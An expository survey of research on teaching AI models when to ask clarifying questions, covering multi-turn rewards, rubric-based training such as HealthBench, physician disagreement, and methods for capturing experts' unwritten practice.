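To fix this, Zhang and colleagues let the conversation continue before anyone chooses. Each rater answers the clarifying question, sees the model's next reply and judges whether it gave them what they wanted. The method then combines the judgements of several raters who meant different things by the same message.

Suppose ten patients send the same message about their blood pressure. A direct answer recommending the usual drug would be right for seven of them, and asking a question first would let the model choose correctly for nine, so the question is the better reply. If the usual drug suited all ten, the two replies would tie. Zhang and colleagues give ties to the direct answer so that the model does not learn to ask unnecessary questions.

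They tested this on short factual questions that people had typed into Google, with language models playing the users. They trained three small models to ask clarifying questions, and compared their method with one that ranked the same clarifying questions using a reward model trained on ordinary single-turn choices. Judging the clarifying questions by the later answer raised the final score by 4 to 6 points out of 100 (F1, which here measures how well the model's answers matched what the different users wanted).

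The models learned what to ask better than when to ask it. When a model based on Llama 2 could either ask a clarifying question or answer directly, its choices agreed with human judgements about which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time. Asking the same number of clarifying questions at random would have achieved 52.1%. The model did somewhat better at recognising when its direct answer would be right (61.9% against 55.4%), which is arguably more useful, since ambiguity does no harm if the model guesses correctly.

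*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) judged each possible reply by the conversations that could follow it. It simulated several more turns after the reply, with a language model playing the user, and scored the whole conversation. The score was higher for success at the task and an engaging exchange, and lower for length. The reply's reward was the average score across the simulated conversations.

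In one of their examples, the choice of reward changes which reply scores higher. A user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately gives code that also removes common words such as "the", which the user didn't ask for. The other asks how the user wants the program to work. A language model judging only the immediate reply rated the code as more helpful. A test of whether the task was complete gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The reward based on later turns was clearly higher for the question.

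Wu and colleagues also tested the trained model, CollabLLM, with 201 people. Each person wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the ordinary model, or the ordinary model with instructions to ask questions. People who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the ordinary model, and finished 10.4% sooner. People who used the model with instructions to ask questions took longest, and one of them complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

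The new habit carried over to other tasks. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the model it started from. But it also asked for clarification needlessly on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

Both methods also depend on simulated users who cooperate. Zhang and colleagues' users knew what they wanted and gave a straight answer to any question about it. The bus driver hid his reluctance by saying "fine". A simulated patient would do that only if the developer already knew that patients do so and built it into the simulation. Otherwise, a model could learn to ask good questions without learning to doubt the answers.

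### Predicting when a question will help

Users in records of real conversations are less cooperative. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, analysed logs from two services that ran on OpenAI's models. Users asked for clarification three times as often as the models did, and made follow-up requests about sixteen times as often.

The first of these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because users and assistants have different jobs. In a third dataset, a person played the assistant and asked for clarification in only 2% of turns, no more often than the models. The difference in follow-ups is harder to explain this way, since users made only 1.7 times as many as the human assistant. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistant.

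Early misunderstandings tended to lead to more. In one of the logs, users had to correct or rephrase something at the first opportunity in 12% of conversations. When they did, they had to do it again on the next turn 30% of the time. The researchers therefore trained a small model to predict, from a user's message alone, whether the user would later need to correct, clarify or add something. Its predictions were only modestly better than chance (an AUC of 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5).

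They used the most confident correct predictions to build RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages. The language models they tried, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaved as the test required on 96% of the messages that needed no question, but on only 2% of those that needed one. When the researchers used the predictions to tell a small Llama model when to ask, it scored 54% overall, compared with an average of 23% for the unaided models.

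That gain is probably overstated, since a similar predictor had selected the test messages. Some of the test's requirements are also debatable. It requires a clarifying question in response to "What causes tailbone pain?", but a doctor could reasonably list the common causes first and then ask about a fall. Even so, the 2% suggests that these models hardly ever took the initiative.

### How often, and how aptly, current models ask

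Models can notice that something is missing from a question and still not ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a set of factual questions, many of them ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer. Su and Cardie attribute this behavior to training that rewards whatever raters find helpful, which fits the other evidence, although they did not test it.

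More recent measurements are higher, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) removed from each question the thing it referred to, much as if someone asked "When did she win it?" without saying who or what. Five models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases, with little difference between them. They answered the rest, often wrongly. When a model answered both versions of a question, it was right only on the full version in 97 cases and right only on the incomplete one in 20.

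*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026) found that when a request lacked key information, agents that carry out long research tasks most often went ahead without acknowledging the gap, even though a wrong assumption at the start can waste the whole effort. When they did acknowledge it, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking the user. GPT-5.4 with search tools was among those that stated assumptions more often. Stating an assumption gives the user something to correct, but it did not reliably lead to better answers.

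How well models choose their questions varies by developer. On the long tasks in *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. A language model made these judgements, so the exact figures are uncertain. Across all the models, questions that left too much unclear were more common when the task failed (48%) than overall (26%). But *Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers programming tasks, reports that extra questions often brought no improvement or made the results worse, while requiring more effort from the user.

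Training aimed at this skill can do much better. The agent *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague requests. Across all requests, including those that were already clear, it correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time. Agents trained with other methods asked about as often but were much worse at choosing when to ask, a difference that a developer would miss by tracking only the number of questions.

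### Satisfied users check less

People who receive help seem to like good questions, but an experiment from November 2026 suggests a danger in using their satisfaction as the reward. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Two of the three answers each person received contained a deliberate mistake that broke a requirement stated in the instructions.

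People whose assistant had asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including the wrong ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey about trust would not have revealed the problem.

They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision they had been asked about. Suppose the assistant asks whether someone would rather fit a new lock themselves or have it fitted, then recommends a locksmith who cannot come within the required week. The person may be more likely to overlook the missed deadline because the answer matches the preference they just gave. The bus driver might be just as pleased that a chatbot had asked about his working day, and not notice that its second suggestion would also make him need the toilet.

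## Learning from rubrics and written standards

Writing down beforehand what a good answer must contain is one way to guard against raters who are too easily pleased. A rubric for the lock question could include "recommends someone who can come within the required week". An answer that missed the deadline would then lose points, even if the customer felt well understood. Experts can also give points for things that raters tend to undervalue, such as clarifying questions. But they have to think of these things first and describe them so that someone else can check them.

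### From criteria to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each question its own list of criteria, each with a weight. A language model acts as judge, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = Σ (weight × met) / Σ weight

Here "met" is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The model being trained writes 16 answers to the same question. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In a variant that worked slightly better, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score out of ten.

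The researchers trained a small model this way on about 20,000 medical questions. On HealthBench, a test physicians helped write, it scored up to 31% higher than a model whose judge had marked answers without a rubric. Generic criteria applied to every question worked less well because they missed what each question required. Other developers have since combined rubrics with checkable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, describes one case in which the combination did better than either reward alone.

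GPT-4o, not experts, wrote most of the rubrics in this study, using reference answers that came with the questions. In a smaller experiment that used HealthBench's own questions, models trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, those trained on rubrics that a language model had derived from reference answers scored 35.9%, and those trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0%. Deriving rubrics from reference answers will appeal to developers because physicians are expensive, but a rubric derived from an answer is unlikely to include anything that the answer leaves out.

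In one published example with this problem, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give over four hours to a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer gives 780 milliequivalents as the full correction and about 150 as the recommended starting dose. The seven criteria cover the formula, the arithmetic, the patient's data, the dose and the reasons for caution. None gives credit for asking what made his blood acidic or for repeating the blood test before giving more, though a doctor at the bedside would presumably do both.

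Gunjal and colleagues also recommend that a judge should be able to apply each criterion without outside context or specialist knowledge. This makes grading cheap and consistent but excludes criteria such as "asks at the right moment", which take a specialist's judgement to apply.

### A question in the wrong place

Suppose the bus driver did get the diuretic. A few days later he tells a chatbot that he has felt dizzy on standing up since he started the tablets. His shift begins in an hour, and he wants to know whether to take today's. A doctor writes this rubric for the reply:

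| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that the tablets can cause dizziness on standing | 4 |
| Tells him not to drive while he is dizzy | 4 |
| Asks about symptoms | 2 |

A careful reply explains the dizziness, tells him not to drive, and, before advising him about the tablet, asks whether he has fainted. It earns all 10 points. A careless reply explains the dizziness, tells him not to drive, advises him to take the tablet as usual, and ends with "Do you have any other symptoms?" It also earns 10 points, although his answer might have changed the advice it had already given. A reply with no question earns 8.

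Suppose four of the model's 16 attempts end with the late question and the other twelve contain no question. The average reward is (4 × 1.0 + 12 × 0.8) / 16 = 0.85. The four replies with the late question score 0.15 above the average, so the model learns to tack a question onto the end. If one attempt had asked at the right point, it would have earned the same 1.0 as those replies, so training would not have favored it over them.

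The doctor could change the criterion to "asks whether he has fainted, and only then advises him about today's tablet". That works for this driver, but if another driver wrote that he had fainted twice, the criterion would reward asking him something he had just said. "Asks about symptoms when necessary" would cover both drivers, but then the judge has to know when asking is necessary. So a rubric can include timing if an expert foresees the moment and writes a criterion for it.

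### What HealthBench rewards

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the reply.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains the scoring with examples from a test of the authors' own company's medical assistant. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, and anything below zero counts as zero. In one conversation, a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia whose joint will not stop bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. A reply earns 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first sentence or two, and loses 10 for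 not directing the clinician to emergency help. The assistant did not mention calling for help, so it missed the first 10 points and lost another 10. It earned 7 points for recommending fluids but missed 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, so it finished with −3 out of a possible 25, which counts as 0.

The physicians also gave points for replying without asking follow-up questions. When a tuberculosis patient's oxygen was dropping, the assistant earned 5 points for a relevant reply that did not seek unnecessary context. In another conversation, someone demanded a definitive cause for a headache and refused to give more information, and the points went to a reply that expressed appropriate uncertainty and recommended seeing a professional.

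HealthBench groups its conversations by theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI search summaries, used 3,474 HealthBench questions. Of these, 495 (14%) belonged to the theme of seeking context and 821 (24%) to responding under uncertainty. But a conversation about uncertainty can also have many criteria about drugs and doses. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of current models, sorted 2,331 individual criteria and checks from several medical tests. It found that 8.6% concerned gathering or clarifying information, while 52% concerned medical accuracy.

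### Where physicians disagree

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer has met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians applying 34 of the more general criteria to models' answers. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Most cases had only two graders, and physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Two people marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so the physicians' agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

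Physicians disagreed most often on seeking context (30.0%) and least often on expressing uncertainty (19.2%). Disagreement also varied with the reason for the uncertainty. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the user had left something out or phrased the question ambiguously, but in 13.4% when medicine had no clear answer, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). They apparently found it harder to agree on how to answer an incomplete question than one that medicine cannot settle.

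Missing information still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest varied unpredictably from case to case. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of that variation may reflect individual physicians' inconsistency. Even so, a developer who uses these criteria as rewards is training on the least reliable judgements in the cases where the model has to decide whether to ask for more information.

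### Current scores

HealthBench is no longer very useful for comparing models. In 2025, OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3. By November 2026, *InclusionMed* had dropped the test after finding that eight models of very different ability scored too similarly on it.

HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench, tests models on tasks in which the users are clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, at the benchmark's launch, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. The size of that lead deserves some caution because OpenAI made both the test and the winning product.

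*InclusionMed* gives newer results by type of criterion, for the ten models that did best across all its tests:

| Type of criterion | Median share met | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical actionability | 79.3% | 89.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Communication and interaction | 78.0% | 82.6% (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Medical accuracy | 72.4% | 77.4% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Information gathering and clarification | 66.1% | 74.2% (GPT-6 Astra) |

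Seven of the ten models were weakest at information gathering, out of eight types. Models now ask far more questions than earlier ones, which almost never asked any, but they are still better at explaining clearly than at finding out what they need to know. The people they had to ask were also clinicians, who can usually say what is relevant. None of the tests in the comparison was mainly about helping patients.

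### Rubrics that ask for more than doctors do

The physicians' 43.7 looks low for people answering questions in their own field. Physicians did no better on *ClinConsensus*, which has 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each. They wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and an independent group judged that the answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%.

Some of those answers were probably poor. But doctors answering a question normally write what the reader needs, and few would work through 30 points. The general criteria behind these rubrics include lifestyle advice, follow-up, the names of guidelines and an explanation of the reasoning. A competent doctor often leaves some of these out, and may be right to. Written standards can therefore include things that professionals seldom do, and omit things that professionals do without mentioning them, as the surgeons did when they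 taught.

It sometimes helps for a rubric to require more than doctors do, such as checking that patients understand. But the extra requirements could lead a model to write very long answers, which is why HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length.

The general criteria in *ClinConsensus* also come close to describing when a model should ask the user for more information. It should ask when the user has provided too little, but not for details of little value to the decision. It should not withhold advice it can already give safely. In a possible emergency, it should either ask about the missing warning signs or say what to do in each case. An experienced doctor would recognise this as good practice, but would still have to decide which details are of little value.

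Across 11 models from late 2025 and early 2026, answers met 60.2% of the criteria that recur from case to case, such as clear communication and safety warnings, but only 38.8% of the criteria about a case's own clinical content. *Health-SCORE* (2026) nevertheless condenses HealthBench's rubrics into 29 general criteria for use as rewards, by grouping criteria that express the same principle in different words. This saves a great deal of expert time, but it also removes details of the original conversations, which a judge may have needed to recognize when the principle applied.

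### Recognising a guideline and following it

If rubrics are expensive, a developer might hope that models already know the relevant guidelines and will apply them. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tested this with 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. For each one, a language model wrote a conversation that applied the recommendation correctly. The models under test first had to identify the recommendation in the conversation and name the guideline it came from. In a separate task, the researchers removed the reply that applied the recommendation, and the models had to supply their own. Four of the eight models did as follows:

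| Model | Identified the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B recognised almost the same share of guideline recommendations, but GPT-5 followed nearly three times as many. Recognising a recommendation therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether a model will follow it. This fits Ryle's view that having a rule and applying it well are different accomplishments.

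The gap between recognising and following recommendations is partly an effect of the test, because spotting a recommendation that somebody has already applied is easier than thinking of it unprompted. The test also counts departures from the guideline as failures, even though a different reply may have been reasonable. Scoring doctors this way has the same drawbacks. However, a panel of 56 clinicians found over 99% of the conversations suitable and largely agreed with the automatic scoring. The newest of the eight models dates from August 2025, so current ones probably follow more of the recommendations.

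### Therapy techniques in a prompt

Developers can also put the standard into the prompt. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied models instructed to use techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment that helps people examine their thoughts. Seven trained peer counsellors chatted with the models about their own problems. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed simulated sessions based on real counselling conversations.

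The practitioners identified 15 ethical risks. For example, the models tended to apply a technique without adapting it to the person's circumstances, and to lecture clients instead of working with them. They also used phrases such as "I understand" that suggested a connection they did not have, and handled some crises badly. The models are all old now, and the study was designed to identify kinds of mistakes, so developers cannot use it to estimate how often a current model would make them.

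These failures are hard to fix by adding more techniques to the prompt. A manual can explain how to question a negative thought, but a counsellor also has to notice when a client would take the question as an accusation that day.

### Guidelines in place of outcomes

In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) object to relying on written standards at all. Doctors spend years in supervised practice, where they see what happens to the patients they treat. Kaul and Khurshid compared the training data of 20 medical models. All the language models had learned from publications, and most had also learned from guidelines. Only four small models, which process medical records as sequences of events instead of text, had trained on real treatments together with their results.

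Kaul and Khurshid compare this with medicine before the 1990s, when many decisions rested on individual experts' opinions and trials often measured blood levels instead of whether patients lived longer. They want developers to use treatment outcomes in both training and testing, so that models can eventually help write guidelines. They also examined 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional and traced about 89% of the clinical ones to guidelines. Another 150 criteria concerned things such as formatting and seeking context.

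*GAPS* (2025) criticizes the original HealthBench for almost the opposite reason. Physicians wrote and weighted its criteria without explaining their priorities, and nothing formally links the criteria to evidence. *GAPS* proposes generating rubrics automatically from guidelines, which would make the scoring more consistent but remove whatever the physicians had added from experience.

Scoring by outcomes could reward some unwritten practices that neither kind of rubric includes. If drivers whose doctors ask about their working day are more likely to keep taking their tablets, a large enough set of records might show it, even if no doctor ever described the habit. But the records would have to show that the doctor asked, and most notes don't. Frail patients would also distort the comparison, as they do when auditors judge departures from guidelines by results, and outcomes would not reveal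 breaches of professional norms that cause no harm.

### Acting as a good professional would

A developer can tell a model to act as a good professional would, rather than specifying the behaviour. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to consider what an ethical, conscientious and competent professional would do in its place, then adjust for the ways an AI differs from a person. It gives some examples, such as working carefully when nobody will check and knowing the limits of one's expertise, but leaves most of the detail to what Claude has already learned about good work in each field.

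OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, first appeared in 2024 and compared the assistant to a talented, high-integrity employee. The 2025 versions also give direct guidance on when to ask questions. The model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking, and can often state its assumption and continue.

Asking what a good professional would do has one clear advantage over a rubric: nobody has to list everything in advance. The model can draw on anything it learned in pretraining, and the pretraining text is fairly rich in professional norms. It includes codes of ethics, disciplinary rulings, memoirs, novels and angry posts by patients whose doctor never looked up from the keyboard. A model could learn from these that a good doctor stops typing when a patient hesitates, even if no guideline mentions it.

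The text contains much less about skill. A novelist may write that the doctor "saw at once that something was wrong", which tells a reader what good doctors do but not what this one saw. That may be why, in Shaikh and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-3.5 to behave like a trained therapist improved the number of questions it asked more than their timing. Current models may time their questions better, but they would need to have learned how from somewhere.

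The professional described in the text is also partly an ideal, because people write more about how doctors should behave than about how they usually do. This helps where real practice falls short, but it helps less where good professionals quietly depart from the official version, since they may have had reasons not to write that down.

Training on a written standard does not add the knowledge missing from it. Anthropic has Claude use its constitution to produce and assess training examples. If no text describes a habit, the model is unlikely to include it when writing an example or detect its absence when assessing one.

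### The trade in expert judgement

Developers pay people for knowledge that is not in the text. Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI (whose researchers wrote *Rubrics as Rewards*) recruit doctors, lawyers and bankers to produce training and test data. These professionals write model answers, compare responses and, increasingly, write rubrics. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 responses for OpenAI's health products alone, according to The Decoder. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025.

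The *ClinConsensus* team describes an assignment of this kind in unusual detail. Its 141 physicians invented cases or adapted real ones, and supplied a reference answer and 30 yes-or-no criteria for each. A case took 8 to 16 hours to write, and another physician spent 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. For most cases, reviewers could return the work up to three times before the team discarded it. The team also dropped cases on which existing models scored above 50%.

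The team estimates the cost at around 1.6 million yuan. Divided by the hours it reports, that is 40 to 46 yuan an hour, or about $6, so at least one of the estimates is probably wrong. Either way, the physicians spent most of a working day or more on each case, far longer than a doctor gets with a patient.

The extra time probably made the cases more accurate and complete. But like other desk work, the format has no patient who answers, no plan that changes halfway through, and no place to record a symptom that the doctor noticed and rightly ignored. A criterion that one physician considers obvious and a reviewer considers unnecessary may be cut during three rounds of revision.

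A doctor who turned the bus driver's visit into one of these cases would probably mention his route in the first paragraph, because it explains why the second-choice drug is correct. The model would then not have to ask about it. She could leave the route out and give points for asking about his working day, but she would have to remember that she learned about the route only because he paused before saying "fine".

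## Methods for capturing unwritten practice

To include that pause in her case, the doctor would have to think of it unprompted, at a desk, perhaps months after the visit. Researchers have tried to make this easier by playing experts a recording of their work, or by showing them a model's mistakes and asking for corrections. They have also tried to do without the expert's own account, by having a model infer experts' habits from examples or by recording real work and its results.

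### Asking experts about a recording

In video-stimulated recall, an interviewer plays a video of part of a consultation to someone who was in it and asks what was going on. *Getting under the skin of the primary care consultation* (Paskins, McHugh and Hassell, 2014) reviews studies that used the method in primary care, where researchers hope the video will prompt a fuller account than an ordinary interview would. A developer could pair each clip with the expert's comment and train a model to predict the comment or the action it recommends.

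Watching a video of their work does not always help professionals explain it. Welink, Van Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Applying evidence-based medicine in general practice*, studied 22 trainee-supervisor pairs of GPs in Belgium and the Netherlands. They recorded about ten consultations per doctor, picked two moments when the doctor had made a decision, and aimed to hold the interview within two weeks. Many doctors could not explain what they saw themselves doing. One supervisor, who had recommended a nasal spray, wondered aloud whether it was because the patient's other medicine caused drowsiness, then gave up and said, "I no longer know why I said that." Older, more experienced doctors had this trouble more often, as Ericsson and Simon's account of practised skills would predict.

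Colleagues often give a different reason for a decision than the person who made it. Welink and colleagues also showed each doctor two of their partner's decisions and asked what reasoning they recognised. The colleague's account mostly or completely matched the doctor's own in 17 of 85 cases, and barely or not at all in 32. Accounts matched better when the pair had already discussed the topic. One supervisor thought a trainee had held off giving an injection because she was not ready to do it alone. The trainee said she was following the standard steps, which start with a week of anti-inflammatory drugs. If a developer had hired the supervisor to annotate the video, the dataset would contain the wrong reason.

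A long delay before the interview makes recall even less reliable. For *Using “Own-Point-of-View” Video and Stimulated Recall to Reveal Physician Thought Processes* (Manojlovich, Cassady and colleagues, 2026), 11 emergency physicians wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours each. Their interviews took place an average of 60 days later, and some physicians no longer remembered the case. Another team that used such cameras held its interviews within an hour or two. Manojlovich and colleagues admit that they could not tell whether physicians were remembering their thoughts or reacting to the video.

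Van Braak, de Groot and colleagues argue in *Eliciting tacit knowledge* (2018) that researchers should stop trying to recover past thoughts, because what a doctor was thinking during one consultation may reveal little about the general knowledge behind it. They would show the doctor a clip and ask "What do you notice when you watch this?" instead of "What were you thinking when you decided to do that?" They accept that the doctor forms the answer during the interview, which is fine for a teacher who wants trainees to reflect. It would be a problem in training data if the developer stored the answer as the cause of the original decision, because sincere explanations given afterwards can be wrong, as those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were. The developer could instead store it as an expert's opinion of the clip, which doesn't depend on memory.

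Laurent St-Martin, a researcher in Moulton's group in Toronto, had ten surgeons watch edited videos of keyhole gallbladder removals and think aloud as if they were in the room. Each had done more than 250 of these operations. Their comments contained many of the "slowing down" moments that Moulton had described, some of which would have been hard to detect in any other way. For example, when a surgeon notices a critical structure and deliberately stays away from it, there may be nothing to see, so even a perfect recording of the surgeon's hands could miss it.

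St-Martin had hoped that the ten surgeons would slow down at similar points, which could then be used for teaching and assessment. They agreed strongly about some moments of concern but differed considerably overall, and St-Martin concluded that a gold standard of surgical judgement might not exist. Some of the variation may come from the method, since a surgeon may notice a danger without mentioning it. Stopping the video at the same points and asking all ten would show which surgeons were concerned but hadn't said so. If their answers still differed, a developer would do better to keep all ten than to train on the majority's.

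Commentary on recordings already exists on a much larger scale for physical skills. For *Ego-Exo4D* (2023), experts watched videos of people playing sport, dancing or repairing bicycles, filmed from the performer's viewpoint and from outside. Two to five experts commented aloud on each video and scored the performance from 1 to 10. *TechCoach* (2024) turned part of this collection into training data by cutting the basketball, soccer and bouldering videos into eight-second clips and discarding those without meaningful commentary. That left 4,843 clips, or about 10.8 hours. A model can learn what a coach would say from these clips, but less about when a coach would stay quiet, because the experts presumably saw nothing worth mentioning in many of the discarded ones.

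### Letting a model work out the rules

If experts struggle to explain what they do, a model might be able to infer it from examples. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly, by looking at how tutors respond when a child makes a mistake in mathematics.

For *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023), Wang, Zhang and colleagues took 700 exchanges from a text-chat tutoring service for American schoolchildren, each ending with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. They then carried out a cognitive task analysis with four experienced teachers. Two rewrote tutors' replies and met the researchers every week to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. The other two checked the resulting three-step framework: identify the type of error, choose a strategy,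 and choose the intention behind it. Teachers also wrote their own replies to the mistakes.

The framework helped only when someone made choices that suited the exchange. Other teachers rated replies against the original tutors' on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-4's replies averaged 0.51 without the framework and 0.83 when the prompt included an expert's choices for that exchange. When the prompt included random choices from the same lists, they averaged 0.26, which was worse than without the framework.

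Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these exchanges, each with the novice's and the expert's reply, and asked it to "extract the thinking process of expert math teachers". It produced an eight-step guide. They also had it write one guide without seeing any exchanges, and another from the exchanges but limited to three steps, like the teachers' framework.

The researchers tested the guides in two ways. First, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes, then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Second, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics each read one guide or none, then replied to five mistakes. The researchers measured how far these novices scored below the experts on usefulness and caring.

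| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies, compared with no guidance | Novices' gap to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews with teachers | +0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, without exchanges | +0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide, from 320 exchanges, limited to three steps | +0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's guide, from 320 exchanges | +0.72 | −0.09 |

The eight-step guide beat the teachers' framework by 0.246 points for GPT-4o's replies and by 0.52 points for the novices', and both differences were statistically significant. The measured gap of −0.09 between novices and experts does not show that the novices had caught up, since the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.78 to 0.61. GPT-4o evidently benefited from the example exchanges, since the resulting replies scored lower and less consistently with only one to three of them, and scores rose with more before levelling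 off.

Much of what the eight-step guide captured seems to have been a habit of encouragement. Compared with the teachers' framework, the guide reduced the novices' gap in caring by 0.82 points, while the difference in usefulness was not significant. The guide's second step is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies from novices who had read it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the teachers' framework, encouragement is one option in a long list. Someone with a few minutes to learn can follow steps more easily than choose from a list, so the format may explain part of the result.

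GPT-4o's replies scored about as highly overall when it used general tips on correcting students, taken from a college tutoring website, as when it used the eight-step guide. The replies based on the tips scored 0.40 points lower on usefulness but 0.31 higher on caring. GPT-4o may therefore have learned something specific to mathematics from the exchanges, but advice on showing care was already on the web. Cho and colleagues also repeated the first test with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Guides based on the exchanges again beat the teachers' framework, but were no longer significantly better than guides the same models wrote without seeing any exchanges.

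The scoring is another reason for caution. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their ratings correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (0.71) but less well for usefulness (0.54). GPT-4o also scored its own replies, written with the eight-step guide, 0.68 points above the experts' replies. In the earlier project, human teachers had rated the experts above every model. The two studies used different models and defined usefulness differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But because GPT-4o rated the experts' replies below its own, its scores are a questionable measure of how much expertise the guide contains.

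The "expert behaviour" was also desk work. The teachers wrote their replies after the lesson, with no pupil waiting, and never found out whether a reply had worked. Each exchange stops after one reply, so GPT-4o probably drew on its general knowledge of teaching for the guide's advice to tutors on ending the interaction. The exchanges also have hidden cues, because the pupil's question was sometimes on a shared whiteboard that the chat log did not include. Of the 280 exchanges set aside for testing, 158 lacked enough information to work out the problem, and Cho and colleagues left these out of the test. The 320 exchanges that GPT-4o learned from were a random sample of those not set aside, so many of them presumably had the same gap.

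The interview method has also had a fairer test, with real pupils. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, built a tool that uses the teachers' framework to suggest replies during a live chat, and randomly gave it to about half of 783 tutors. Pupils whose tutor had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson, and 9 points more likely if the tutor had a low rating. Tutors with the tool also asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise, which the researchers counted as an improvement. By contrast, the guide in Cho and colleagues' study pushed novices towards opening with praise, and their scores rose. The *Tutor CoPilot* trial could not measure effects on end-of-year results as planned, because pupils moved between tutors with and without the tool. The short-test results still show that interviews with four teachers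 captured something that helped children learn.

### Collecting corrections

People often notice a habit only when somebody else gets it wrong. *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) uses this to build simulated patients for new counsellors to practise on. An experienced counsellor chats with a patient played by GPT-4 and can praise a reply, criticise it or rewrite it. A language model turns each reaction into a general principle, such as responding to encouragement with hesitation, and adds it to the patient's instructions.

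Twenty-five counsellors produced 123 principles this way. Before they added any, they found the simulated patients too articulate and too willing to accept help. One said that getting real patients to share was "as challenging as pulling teeth". Some had written "reluctant" in the patient's description, but the patient didn't act that way until they objected to particular replies. The counsellors added mistrust or hesitation about seeking help to 14 of the 25 patients. In an early trial, counsellors had also found it confusing to create a "realistic" patient, because real patients behave in so many ways. They found it easier to recreate a difficult case they remembered.

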